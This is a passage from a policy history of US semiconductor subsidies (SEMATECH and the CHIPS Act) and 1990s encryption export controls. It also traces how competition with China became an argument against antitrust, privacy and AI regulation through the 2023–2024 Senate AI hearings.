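More favorable assessments relied on what members said and did. Intel believed that better production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for an investment of about $17 million a year. In *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), GAO concluded that such an alliance could improve an industry's technological position, though it was unsure whether the success could be repeated elsewhere. SEMATECH's board decided in 1994 to decline federal money after fiscal year 1996, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). Members then continued the consortium and paid more than before, which Flamm and Wang consider the best evidence that it was useful to them. But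 their willingness to pay also raises the question of whether they would have covered the full cost from the start.

The companies and the Pentagon wanted different things from lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SEMATECH and the Pentagon paid two American manufacturers to develop machines that could compete with those of Nikon and Canon. The subsidy produced good technology but did not make companies favor a domestic supply chain. The Pentagon wanted American chip makers to buy the new machines, but several leading companies preferred to keep their Japanese suppliers, who gave them early access to new models. In 2001 ASML, a Dutch company that later dominated the market, bought the main surviving American business.

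The task force was partly wrong in predicting that the manufacture of other chips, including microprocessors, would follow DRAM overseas. American companies never regained their old share of DRAM, but the industry recovered through microprocessors. SEMATECH may have helped, so the recovery does not prove that the country would have been safe without it. However, the recovery is evidence against the claim that an industry that loses memory chips must lose the rest. Advanced manufacturing later moved abroad despite SEMATECH, mostly to Taiwan and South Korea.

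### How the CHIPS Act passed

By 2020 the United States made only about an eighth of the world's chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made most of the advanced ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) was again asking for federal money. Its report *Sparking Innovation* (2020), based on research the association had commissioned, claimed that each dollar of federal spending on chip research had added $16.50 to the American economy. The estimate was for research, but most of the money Congress later provided was for factories.

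In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to subsidize chip factories. The Senate voted 96 to 4 to add a version to the annual defense authorization bill, the same route Congress had used for SEMATECH. That version became law in January 2021, but it authorized the program without funding it. Meanwhile Chuck Schumer and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had been promoting a separate bill to expand federal science funding to compete with China. In June 2021 the Senate voted 68 to 32 for a bill that combined the two plans and included $52 billion for chips. The House passed a more partisan version by 222 to 210 in February 2022, and negotiations between the chambers then stalled.

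The pandemic had made the issue familiar to people who had never thought about Taiwan, and the chip shortage that followed won support for the CHIPS Act. Carmakers canceled chip orders in early 2020 and could not get enough when demand returned, so factories stood idle and car prices rose. *Ensuring Microelectronics Superiority*, a later report by a Defense Science Board task force, noted that the auto industry was still suffering from the shortage and that the pandemic had shown how fragile supply chains were for the military too. But carmakers mostly lacked cheap, older chips, whereas the security argument was mainly about the advanced chips that a Chinese attack on Taiwan would cut off. The final act was aimed mostly at the security problem and reserved only $2 billion of its factory grants for older chips.

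Companies also applied pressure. In June 2022 Intel postponed the groundbreaking ceremony for a factory in Ohio because Congress had not provided the money. The next month senators received a classified briefing on the risks of depending on foreign chips, then passed a slimmed-down bill by 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans in favor. Ted Cruz voted no, as did Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, who called the bill corporate welfare. After Democrats announced a deal on a separate climate and tax bill, House Republican leaders urged their members to reject the chips bill, but 24 Republicans joined nearly all Democrats in voting for it, and it passed 243 to 187. President Biden signed the chips bill in August.

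The CHIPS Act provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in factory incentives and $11 billion for research programs at the Commerce Department. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories. The grants went to chip makers, and states such as Arizona, Ohio and New York stood to gain factories. The act guaranteed construction unions locally prevailing wages. It also promised universities larger science budgets, much of which Congress never funded.

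To satisfy members of Congress who were worried about China, the CHIPS Act barred companies that took a grant from significantly expanding advanced chip production there for ten years, though they could still make some older chips for the Chinese market. The Commerce Department later defined a significant expansion of an advanced plant as more than 5 percent. By contrast, the controls on selling AI chips to China, which the administration introduced two months after the act, covered companies whether or not they had taken a grant.

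### Childcare, wages and the security aim

In February 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced further conditions for companies seeking more than $150 million. They had to explain how they would provide affordable childcare for factory and construction workers, and share some of their profits with the government if those profits greatly exceeded their forecasts. Critics complained that Democrats were using a security program to get social policies that Congress had refused to pass. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, a liberal, called the approach "everything-bagel liberalism" and argued that a program meant to reduce reliance on Taiwan might fail because it was trying to do so much else.

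In March 2024 Matt Cole and Chris Nicholson of the investment firm Strive argued in The Hill that the CHIPS Act had already failed because its diversity requirements had driven chip makers away, pointing to delays at Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Within two months all three companies had reached preliminary agreements for billions of dollars in grants, so the requirements had not driven them away. It is less clear how much the requirements delayed construction. Raimondo defended the childcare requirement as a way to recruit enough workers, especially women, and TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for its delay in Arizona. But TSMC also wanted to bring in technicians from Taiwan, which local unions opposed, so protecting American workers sometimes conflicted with building quickly.

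Critics complained that such conditions delayed the factories. Their reasoning was similar to the China argument against AI regulation, but they were objecting to the terms of a subsidy that many of them supported.

### Grants become shares

The Biden administration had signed contracts for most of the CHIPS Act's factory money by January 2025. In March, President Trump told Congress that the act was "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked it to take back what was left. Congress did not repeal the act, and the Republican tax law of July 2025 raised the credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, which helped chip makers without imposing any of Raimondo's conditions. Meanwhile, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began renegotiating the grants.

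In August 2025 the government took about a tenth of Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in federal support, some of which the company had already received. Most of the money came from awards that the Biden administration had promised as grants. Young, who had helped write the act, said the law was never meant to let the government take a large stake in a company (Nazzaro 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Sanders, who had voted against the act, welcomed the deal because taxpayers would share in any profits. The deal made the government one of Intel's largest shareholders under a Republican administration, whereas an earlier Republican administration had hesitated in 1987 to pay half the cost of a research consortium.

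The administration has since made such stakes a regular condition of aid. In July 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven companies $874 million in exchange for minority stakes, including up to $300 million for the manufacturer GlobalFoundries. Although the method of support had changed, Lutnick still made the combined argument, saying the investments would "create high-paying jobs and keep America at the forefront of the semiconductor industry." In October the department made final research awards of up to $389 million to four companies working on power chips and related materials, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026).

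The results so far are mixed. TSMC began mass production of advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in March 2025 it raised its planned American investment from $65 billion to $165 billion. Biden's supporters credit the grants for the increase, while Trump credits the threat of tariffs. Both were in place at the time, so the announcement is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Intel has delayed the opening of its first Ohio factory from 2025 to 2030 or 2031. Taiwan still makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a war there would cause a severe shortage.

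### Why companies accept conditions they would fight as rules

Both chip programs were politically easier than AI regulation because a subsidy gives companies a reason to join a coalition, while a regulation usually gives them a reason to fight it. The SIA could bring legislators the names of companies and the sites of future factories, and the cost was spread thinly across all taxpayers. The cost of a safety rule falls on a few companies that can afford good lobbyists, while the benefit, an averted disaster, is spread across everyone and hard to see.

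Even so, the CHIPS Act imposed something close to regulation. Companies that took its funding accepted ten-year limits on their business in China, and several later gave the government shares. They would probably have fought a law that imposed either condition without payment. This suggests that the government can get companies to accept restrictions when they need its money. That would be harder with frontier AI companies, which have raised enormous sums from private investors. They might still want federal contracts, land or electricity, and Congress could attach safety conditions to those.

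Such conditions can bind only companies that want government support. Cypress Semiconductor stayed out of SEMATECH, complaining about its cost, and lost little besides early access to the results. A chip maker can likewise refuse a CHIPS grant and expand in China as far as other laws allow. This would be a serious weakness in a safety rule, because the company most willing to take risks might also be the one to refuse the money.

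## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Unlike the chip makers, American software companies began the 1990s with an economic argument but no security argument. They wanted to sell programs with strong encryption to foreign customers, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to stop them. By January 2000, when the government gave the companies most of what they had asked for, they were also arguing that strong encryption protected the country.

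### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper has no faster method than trying every possible key. A key of *n* binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1997 a student at Berkeley broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken about 26 years.

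For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption were governments and armed forces, so the United States put it on the Munitions List with weapons. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a two-year National Research Council study done for Congress, describes the rules that followed from this classification. The State Department could refuse to license a munition on broad grounds of national interest, and no court could review the decision. Unlike the Commerce Department, which licensed goods with both civilian and military uses, the State Department did not have to consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent product. A software company could therefore prove that its customer would buy from a German supplier instead and still be denied a license.

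In 1992 the NSA agreed to quick approval for mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. The council's committee found no technical basis for that limit and suspected it was a political compromise. Software made only for banking could use keys of any length, because security officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong encryption and that this served the national interest.

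Even weak encryption could hinder the NSA's interception of messages if enough people used it, as Diffie and Landau (2000) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second in which to select a message for recording. An encrypted message stands out and is recorded when few people encrypt, but when many do, the equipment can no longer sort the traffic and its disks fill up. Diffie and Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that opposed the controls, but this point supports the NSA's case.

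### The Clipper chip

The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) worried that encryption would make wiretaps useless inside the United States, where anyone could legally use any encryption. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a solution in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993): the Clipper chip, which government engineers had designed to scramble telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the manufacturer would deposit two numbers for each chip in separate databases run by different organizations. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both numbers and decode the calls. Using the chip would be voluntary, but the government planned to buy several thousand devices to start the market.

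The White House denied that the country had to choose between economic and security interests, and called the tension between them "false." It said Clipper would protect companies' secrets without letting terrorists and drug dealers hide their communications, and that American companies might be able to export it. This argument for keeping control of encryption appealed to both interests, but few companies bought the devices, and foreigners had little reason to want a telephone whose keys the US government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the escrow feature and keep the encryption.

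The administration kept using the export rules to promote key escrow. In 1995 it offered to let companies export software with 64-bit encryption if a party the government trusted held the keys.

The government had some evidence that its export controls worked. Much of the traffic it intercepted abroad was still unencrypted, and the National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies offered everyday programs with encryption built in. But the controls could not stop major powers from designing their own ciphers, and hostile governments were unlikely to have qualms about copying American software.

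### Industry's $60 billion forecast

Walker (1993), the president of a computer security company, told Congress that the controls were keeping American industry out of a rapidly growing international market. The controls also weakened the encryption Americans used. Software companies earned about half their revenue abroad and did not want to pay to market and support two versions of each product, so many sold only the version with weak encryption. Netscape could legally sell Americans a boxed copy of its web browser with 128-bit encryption, but most Americans used the 40-bit version, which anyone in the world could download, because downloading was easier.

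The best-known estimate of the cost came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 companies that included IBM and AT&T. It expected American companies to sell $200 billion worth of computer systems in 2000. The controls could cost them as much as 30 percent of that, according to a San Francisco Examiner item, *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996):

$200 billion × 0.30 = $60 billion a year

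This was the top of a range. The group estimated that $3 billion to $6 billion in sales of encryption products was at risk, plus $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of associated computer systems. The second figure is ten times the first because it counts the price of a whole system as lost when the seller cannot include the encryption a customer wants. Some sales are lost this way, since a bank may reject a network that fails one basic requirement. But customers also turn down bids because of price, and very few people bought word processors for their encryption. The result depends almost entirely on the percentage used, and at 15 percent the loss is half as large.

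Campaigners soon dropped the qualifications. In March 1997, Ira Rubinstein, a Microsoft lawyer, testified to a House subcommittee for the Business Software Alliance, a trade group. His *Prepared Statement of Ira Rubinstein* (1997) cited a study estimating that the losses "will be $60 billion annually." Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* applied the figure to makers of encryption, although most of the supposed loss was in computers.

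Other estimates were much lower. Rubinstein's own trade group had said in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion in revenue was at risk, and a survey for the same year found known losses of $160 million. The National Research Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. The Washington Post reported in *Encryption rules hurt exporters* (1996) that a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA assigned no dollar value to lost sales. The study found that customers, who could not judge how strong a product was, sometimes chose foreign ones because they were labeled as stronger.

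Lost sales also overstate the cost to the country, because workers and investors who lose one market can usually produce something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* put the cost of all American export controls at between $500 million and $14 billion a year. Slower long-term growth could add to that, but the amount is very uncertain.

### A security argument for strong encryption

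The council's report, published in May 1996, gave opponents of the controls an authoritative security argument. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the committee, and its members included a retired deputy director of the NSA. Thirteen of the 16 were cleared to see classified material, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without it. This made it harder for officials to answer critics by appealing to secret information.

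The National Research Council committee accepted that encryption would hinder some investigations and intelligence work, but it objected to framing the debate as privacy and business against national security. Foreign spies were stealing American companies' secrets electronically, and intruders could attack the networks behind banks, the power grid and air traffic control. Because encryption helped protect against both threats, the committee wrote that encryption "also supports the national security of the United States." The export rules left Americans with weaker products, so the rules harmed security as well as helping it.

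The committee also argued that losing sales to foreign competitors could harm national security. Companies seeking an export license had to show the government how their products worked. If foreign companies took over the market, the NSA would know less about the encryption its targets used, and foreign governments might press their own companies to sell Americans products with hidden weaknesses.

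The report gave the companies only part of what they wanted. It recommended relaxing the controls gradually but keeping some of them to "buy time" for the NSA to adapt. Under its proposal, companies could easily export 56-bit products, but they could export stronger ones quickly only to approved customers who agreed to hand over decrypted information in response to a lawful request.

Opponents quickly made use of the report. A Senate subcommittee chaired by Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, planned to discuss it at hearings in June, according to Tech Monitor. In his testimony the following year, Rubinstein said the country needed widespread encryption "to protect our national and economic security," and cited a congressional audit of attacks on Defense Department computers. By 1999 the head of CCIA, another technology trade group, was saying that exporting stronger encryption was "affirmatively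 in our national security interest." Companies had an obvious motive for making this claim, but it was probably more persuasive because a committee that included former security officials had made it first.

### The SAFE bill and the Bernstein case

Representative Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, sponsored the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) Act. It would have relaxed the export rules, protected Americans' right to use any encryption and barred the government from requiring key escrow. Its early cosponsors included Bob Barr, a conservative Republican from Georgia, and Maxine Waters, a liberal Democrat from California. Software companies wanted to export encryption, and civil-liberties groups wanted to keep the government out of private messages. Free-market groups could support both aims. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy* cited both the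 Bill of Rights and the danger of exporting "jobs and opportunities."

This was close to Yandle's pattern, with the companies as bootleggers and the privacy groups as Baptists. But several civil-liberties groups disliked the bill's new crime of using encryption to conceal a felony. Some companies also kept quiet in public, telling the National Research Council in confidence that they feared criticism would count against their next license application.

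The bill had 61 cosponsors in March 1997 and more than 250 by 1999, a majority of the House, but it never reached a floor vote because several committees had jurisdiction over it. The Judiciary Committee approved it, but the committees responsible for the armed services and intelligence rewrote it in 1997 and again in 1999. The Intelligence Committee's 1997 version would have required encryption products sold inside the United States to give police access, which was the opposite of what Goodlatte wanted. Members of the committees that rewrote the bill had heard the new security argument but preferred the arguments made by the FBI and the NSA.

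The argument won more support in the Senate. John McCain, an Arizona Republican and former naval officer, had backed a bill in 1997 that encouraged key escrow. In 1999 he sponsored the PROTECT Act, which would have let companies export 128-bit products to a broad group of users, according to a summary given at a Senate hearing. Companies could also have exported any product as strong as those generally available from foreign suppliers. The PROTECT Act did not become law either.

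Meanwhile, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley and discuss it at open meetings. The rules forbade this without a license, so he sued in February 1995, arguing that this was censorship. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, counts as speech under the First Amendment. She later held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed, two to one. That September the court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

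### How the administration relaxed the controls

President Clinton could change the export rules without Congress, and did so in stages. In late 1996 his administration moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to Commerce Department control. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop products with "key recovery," a new name for much the same idea as escrow. Rubinstein complained that little had changed, because the administration had exempted encryption from the Commerce Department's usual duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad.

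In 1998 the Clinton administration dropped most of the key recovery requirement. It allowed general export of 56-bit products, and export of stronger ones to subsidiaries of American companies, insurance companies and some other users. In September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most customers after a technical review, except in countries it listed as supporting terrorism. Companies and privacy groups criticized the draft rules, and the final version of January 2000 was less restrictive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. Controls continued in a reduced form through the technical review.

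### How the predictions turned out

Industry was right that foreign companies would enter the market. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a 1999 survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, counted 805 products from 35 countries, 22 percent more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used encryption stronger than 56-bit. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the survey. The survey did not measure sales.

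The best example of a lost market was Brokat, a German company that provided stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market for Internet banking software. Encryption brought in no more than 10 percent of its revenue, so American companies could lose much larger sales because they couldn't offer strong encryption. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, after the dot-com crash, and American companies continued to dominate browsers, operating systems and databases. Nobody can say what they would have lost if the controls had stayed, but they had kept their lead through seven years of strict limits, which makes the estimate of $60 billion a year look much too high.

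The FBI's warning came true slowly. The federal courts' annual wiretap reports recorded no case in the first decade of the 2000s in which encryption prevented police from reading an intercepted message, but by 2019 it was defeating hundreds of wiretaps a year. The NSA found other methods. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that it was spending about $250 million a year on a program that included secretly influencing the design of commercial products. That suggests losing export controls hurt the agency enough to justify an expensive substitute but did not cripple it.

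The committee's claim that exporting weak encryption endangered Americans also gained support 15 years after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites, including the NSA's, into using the weak "export" encryption of the 1990s, which programmers had never removed.

The September 2001 attacks did not revive the controls, an outcome reflected in the title of a later article by Diffie and Landau, *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*. Within days of the attacks, Senator Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, called for guaranteed government access to encrypted messages, but he soon dropped the idea. Some law-enforcement officials later asked Congress to ban encryption that police could not open even with a warrant. ITIF's *Why New Calls to Subvert Commercial Encryption Are Unjustified* (2020) opposed a ban on both security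 and economic grounds, saying it would make products less secure and damage American competitiveness.

### Why the controls gave way

The new security argument was only one of several pressures on the administration. The May 1999 ruling for Bernstein came four months before the big relaxation, and the government had reason to fear losing again. Because his case concerned publishing source code, it helps explain why the final rules were so lenient toward code that anyone could read, but not why Microsoft could suddenly sell finished 128-bit products abroad.

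The foreign supply of encryption products had been growing since at least 1993, but the NSA had not changed its position. That supply became harder to ignore once American allies declined to adopt key escrow, and in June 1999 Germany announced that it would not restrict encryption. Technical change explains the timing better. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit message in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000. After that, 56 bits was no longer a credible compromise. Online shopping also gave millions of people a reason to want encryption, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Diffie and Landau found it hard to say whether the fight over Clipper had led to the later concessions or whether technology and markets would have forced them anyway.

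Opponents of the export controls gained support after they found a security argument. Most of the SAFE bill's cosponsors signed on after the council's report, and members who worried about looking weak on defense could now cite a committee of former officials. The gain was limited, since the House committees that specialized in security never accepted the argument, and the companies might eventually have won without it.

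Encryption was also unusually hard to control. Anyone could copy a program at almost no cost and send it abroad over a telephone line, and MIT Press published the code of Pretty Good Privacy, a popular encryption program, as a book. Companies that sell AI chips now make a similar argument about foreign supply, that controls help Chinese competitors win markets, but making chips requires factories, which cannot be copied the way software can.

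## How competition with China became an argument against regulating technology companies, 2017–2024

In the 1990s, American software companies warned about foreign competitors that mostly came from friendly countries, such as the German company Brokat. After 2017, American technology companies could point to China, which was both a competitor and a military rival. By 2024, companies and former officials had cited competition with China to oppose antitrust bills, privacy bills and proposals to pause AI development.

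### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's goals were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its targets for the size of the industry rose from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) in 2030.

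In its 2017 plan for AI, China's State Council called the technology a new focus of international competition and told military and civilian researchers to share their results. It also wanted a first set of AI laws and ethical rules by 2025, which got less attention in Washington. That November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a Washington conference that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. He was in effect presenting the plan's targets as a forecast. Beijing uses such plans partly to signal to local governments what to subsidize, so they are better evidence of what it wants than of what it will achieve. In 2025 American companies still had the strongest models, though Chinese ones were close behind.

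### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 through the annual defense authorization act, the same kind of bill it had used for SEMATECH. It asked the commission how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defense needs, so the members started by assuming that the country needed more AI. Members of Congress appointed 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the secretaries of defense and commerce appointed the rest.

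Schmidt chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other commissioners worked for companies that sold cloud computing to the government or wanted to. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. There was a good reason to appoint these four, since few people outside such companies had built AI systems on a large scale, but they were also advising the government on how much to spend on things their employers sold. A privacy group sued over the commission's closed meetings, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to open them to the public.

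In March 2021 the commissioners published a final report of more than 750 pages, warning that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Several of their main recommendations became policy, at least in part.

| Recommendation | What happened by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Subsidize chip factories, with a 40 percent tax credit | Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, with a 25 percent credit |
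| Work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep advanced chip-making machines from China | The United States imposed controls in October 2022, and both allies tightened theirs in 2023 |
| Give academic researchers shared computing power | The National Science Foundation opened a pilot program in January 2024 |
| Raise federal spending on non-defense AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the figure in May 2024, but Congress did not provide the money |
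| Create a White House council on technology competition, led by the vice president | No president created one |
| Found a national academy to train digital experts for the government | Congress did not found one |

The policies that succeeded had other powerful backers. Cornyn and Warner, for example, introduced their bill to subsidize chipmaking nine months before the commission's final report. The commission deserves more credit for the $32 billion figure, which senators took directly from its report.

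The commissioners gave opponents of regulation less support than their backgrounds might suggest. They called the concentration of the AI industry a "threat" to American competitiveness, because a few companies were hiring away the talent and startups could not afford the computing power. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors stricter rules for technology companies, credits them with a detailed analysis of this problem in *US-China AI Race* (2023), its critical history of the race argument. But the commissioners proposed public funding rather than antitrust enforcement. The institute objected that a shared computing program would probably have to rent its machines from the same few companies, which would gain revenue and influence.

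In October 2021, the month the commission closed, Schmidt founded the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project with the commission's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. The new group was more openly skeptical of regulation and recommended "non-regulatory approaches to governance" for AI. The AI Now Institute said the group did not clearly define these approaches.

### Antitrust and the former security officials

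At a Senate hearing in April 2018, a news photographer captured the notes of Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook. They included an answer in case a senator asked about breaking up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." A year later his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg, said that Americans who worried about the size of their own technology companies should also worry about Chinese ones, which "are not going to be broken up."

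In June 2021, after a 16-month investigation of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, the House Judiciary Committee approved a package of antitrust bills. One would have let the government force the largest platforms to sell businesses that competed with the platforms' own customers. Others would have restricted the platforms' acquisitions and made them share data with competing services. In September CCIA, a trade group that represented all four companies and had campaigned against encryption controls in the 1990s, published a paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security. CCIA warned that foreign companies could use the sharing rules to get Americans' data, and that the merger limits would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals.

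Congress could address the warning about data by changing the definition of who was entitled to it. The complaint about mergers was harder to address, because few Chinese companies had enough American users for the bills to cover them. But that complaint was mainly economic, and it assumed that big companies innovate more when they can buy small ones.

On September 15, twelve former security officials made a similar case to the leaders of both parties in the House. The signers included Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and two former directors of national intelligence, Dan Coats and John Negroponte. The Hill's *Former national security officials warn antitrust bills could help China* quotes their request for "more deliberate analysis" of how the bills would affect competition with China. They did not ask Congress to reject the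 bills outright. Project DISCO's *Former Intel, Defense Officials* (2021), a post on CCIA's blog, published their warning the same day that the bills could "put sensitive U.S. data and IP in the hands of Beijing."

Axios' *Ex-intel officials claim antitrust could hurt U.S. in China tech race* (2021), the first report of the letter, noted that several signers sat on the boards of, or worked for, organizations that took money from technology companies. A week later Politico reported that all twelve had financial ties to major technology companies, directly or through such organizations, according to a Daily Caller News Foundation article on conservative groups that supported the bills. Coats worked for the law firm King & Spalding and had helped write a study concluding that the bills endangered security, according to Competition Policy International's *New Study Says Antitrust Bills Put US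 Security at Risk*. The firm had represented Google in the House investigation.

The Biden administration had already rejected the argument in its July 2021 executive order on competition, in which it wrote that the answer to foreign monopolies was not "the tolerance of domestic monopolization." After the officials' letter, David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, told Axios that the lack of competition had caused a "very dangerous" decline in innovation, which was itself a threat to national security. The subcommittee's top Republican, Ken Buck of Colorado, also supported the bills. EFF, a civil-liberties group, argued that a company that has captured its market has no reason to innovate.

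By then, China was also no longer leaving its largest companies alone, which undermined Sandberg's comparison. Its regulators stopped the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, in November 2020, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion the following April, and were reportedly trying to break up Ant's payments app in the week of the letter. The signers did not mention this. The crackdown did not settle the argument, since it cost Chinese technology companies much of their stock market value and Beijing later eased it.

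After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, former officials made much the same request, this time citing the threat from Russia. In April, seven of them signed the *Open Letter from Former Defense, Intelligence, Homeland Security, and Cyber Officials* (2022), which dealt mainly with Russian disinformation and cyberattacks. Panetta, Michael Morell (a former acting director of the CIA), and Frances Townsend (a former White House adviser) had also signed the first letter. The new letter praised the platforms for showing the world Russian atrocities and warned that giving all business users equal access would create "an open door for foreign adversaries." A footnote disclosed that the law firm of Jeh Johnson, a former secretary of homeland security, had technology clients with an interest in the bills, but the letter disclosed no ties for the other six.

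In 2022, Robert O'Brien, Trump's last national security adviser, John Ratcliffe, a former director of national intelligence, and another former Trump official wrote to congressional leaders that China would welcome anything that weakened American technology companies. They did not disclose that they had a paying client. Fang (2024), in *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms*, found tax records showing that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had paid O'Brien's consulting firm at least $1,012,500. CCIA meanwhile cited O'Brien as if he were a neutral expert.

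### Did the argument stop the bills?

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, the bill that came closest to passing, would have stopped the largest platforms from favoring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, sponsored it in the Senate. The Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 to 6 in January 2022, four months after the first letter from officials. Five Republicans voted yes, including Ted Cruz, who three years later cited competition with China in arguing against AI rules. Schumer, then the majority leader, never scheduled a full Senate vote, and the bill died when that Congress ended in January 2023. Klobuchar reintroduced it that year, but it again died without a full Senate vote.

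Fang concluded that the lobbying had "paid off," because every major technology antitrust bill of the previous four years had died. The companies did spend heavily. CCIA alone spent $77 million in 2022 and listed defeating the bill among its top priorities. But the payments and letters show only that the companies thought the security argument was worth paying for, not that it changed any senator's mind. The committee vote suggests that most of the senators who had studied the bill did not find the argument decisive.

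The argument affected the bill's text, and the sponsors seem to have tried to address it. The Senate version did not require platforms to give equal treatment to businesses that the Chinese government controlled or that posed a clear security risk, and the committee widened the bill's coverage to include the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. In December 2022, concern about China helped a smaller antitrust bill through Congress. It raised the fees for large mergers and made merging companies disclose subsidies from China and other hostile governments.

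Other factors may also explain why the bill did not get a vote. In June 2022 four Democratic senators asked Klobuchar to change it because they feared it would stop platforms from removing hate speech. Democrats held only 50 seats and had little time for bills that divided them. Companies also told voters that the bill would ruin services they liked, such as Amazon Prime. Schumer alone decided not to hold the vote and did not have to explain why, so nobody outside his office can say how much China mattered.

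Companies used the same argument against privacy rules. Zuckerberg said in 2018 that requiring consent for facial recognition could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In September 2022 a vice president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in objecting to parts of a federal privacy bill. China had passed a national privacy law the year before, and the United States still has none.

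### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, then chaired six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy and technology. The three in 2023 covered general rules and legislation, and the three in 2024 covered journalism, faked election videos and the views of former employees of AI companies.

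In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach analyzed all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, looking for beliefs about AI that participants shared. Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs, which senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism."

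AI nationalism appeared in both industry and the Senate. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules only for particular uses of AI, to avoid hindering innovation. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, told senators to balance security concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead in this technology area." Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that China was building AI to reinforce Communist Party values and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets.

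These examples show that the language was common but not how common, because Leach gives representative quotations and no counts. The category is also much broader than the China argument. Montgomery's remark does not mention China, and Coons was asking for government action. It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings. Leach writes that industry supplied ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight classed purely as technology industry and past or present industry ties noted for five more.

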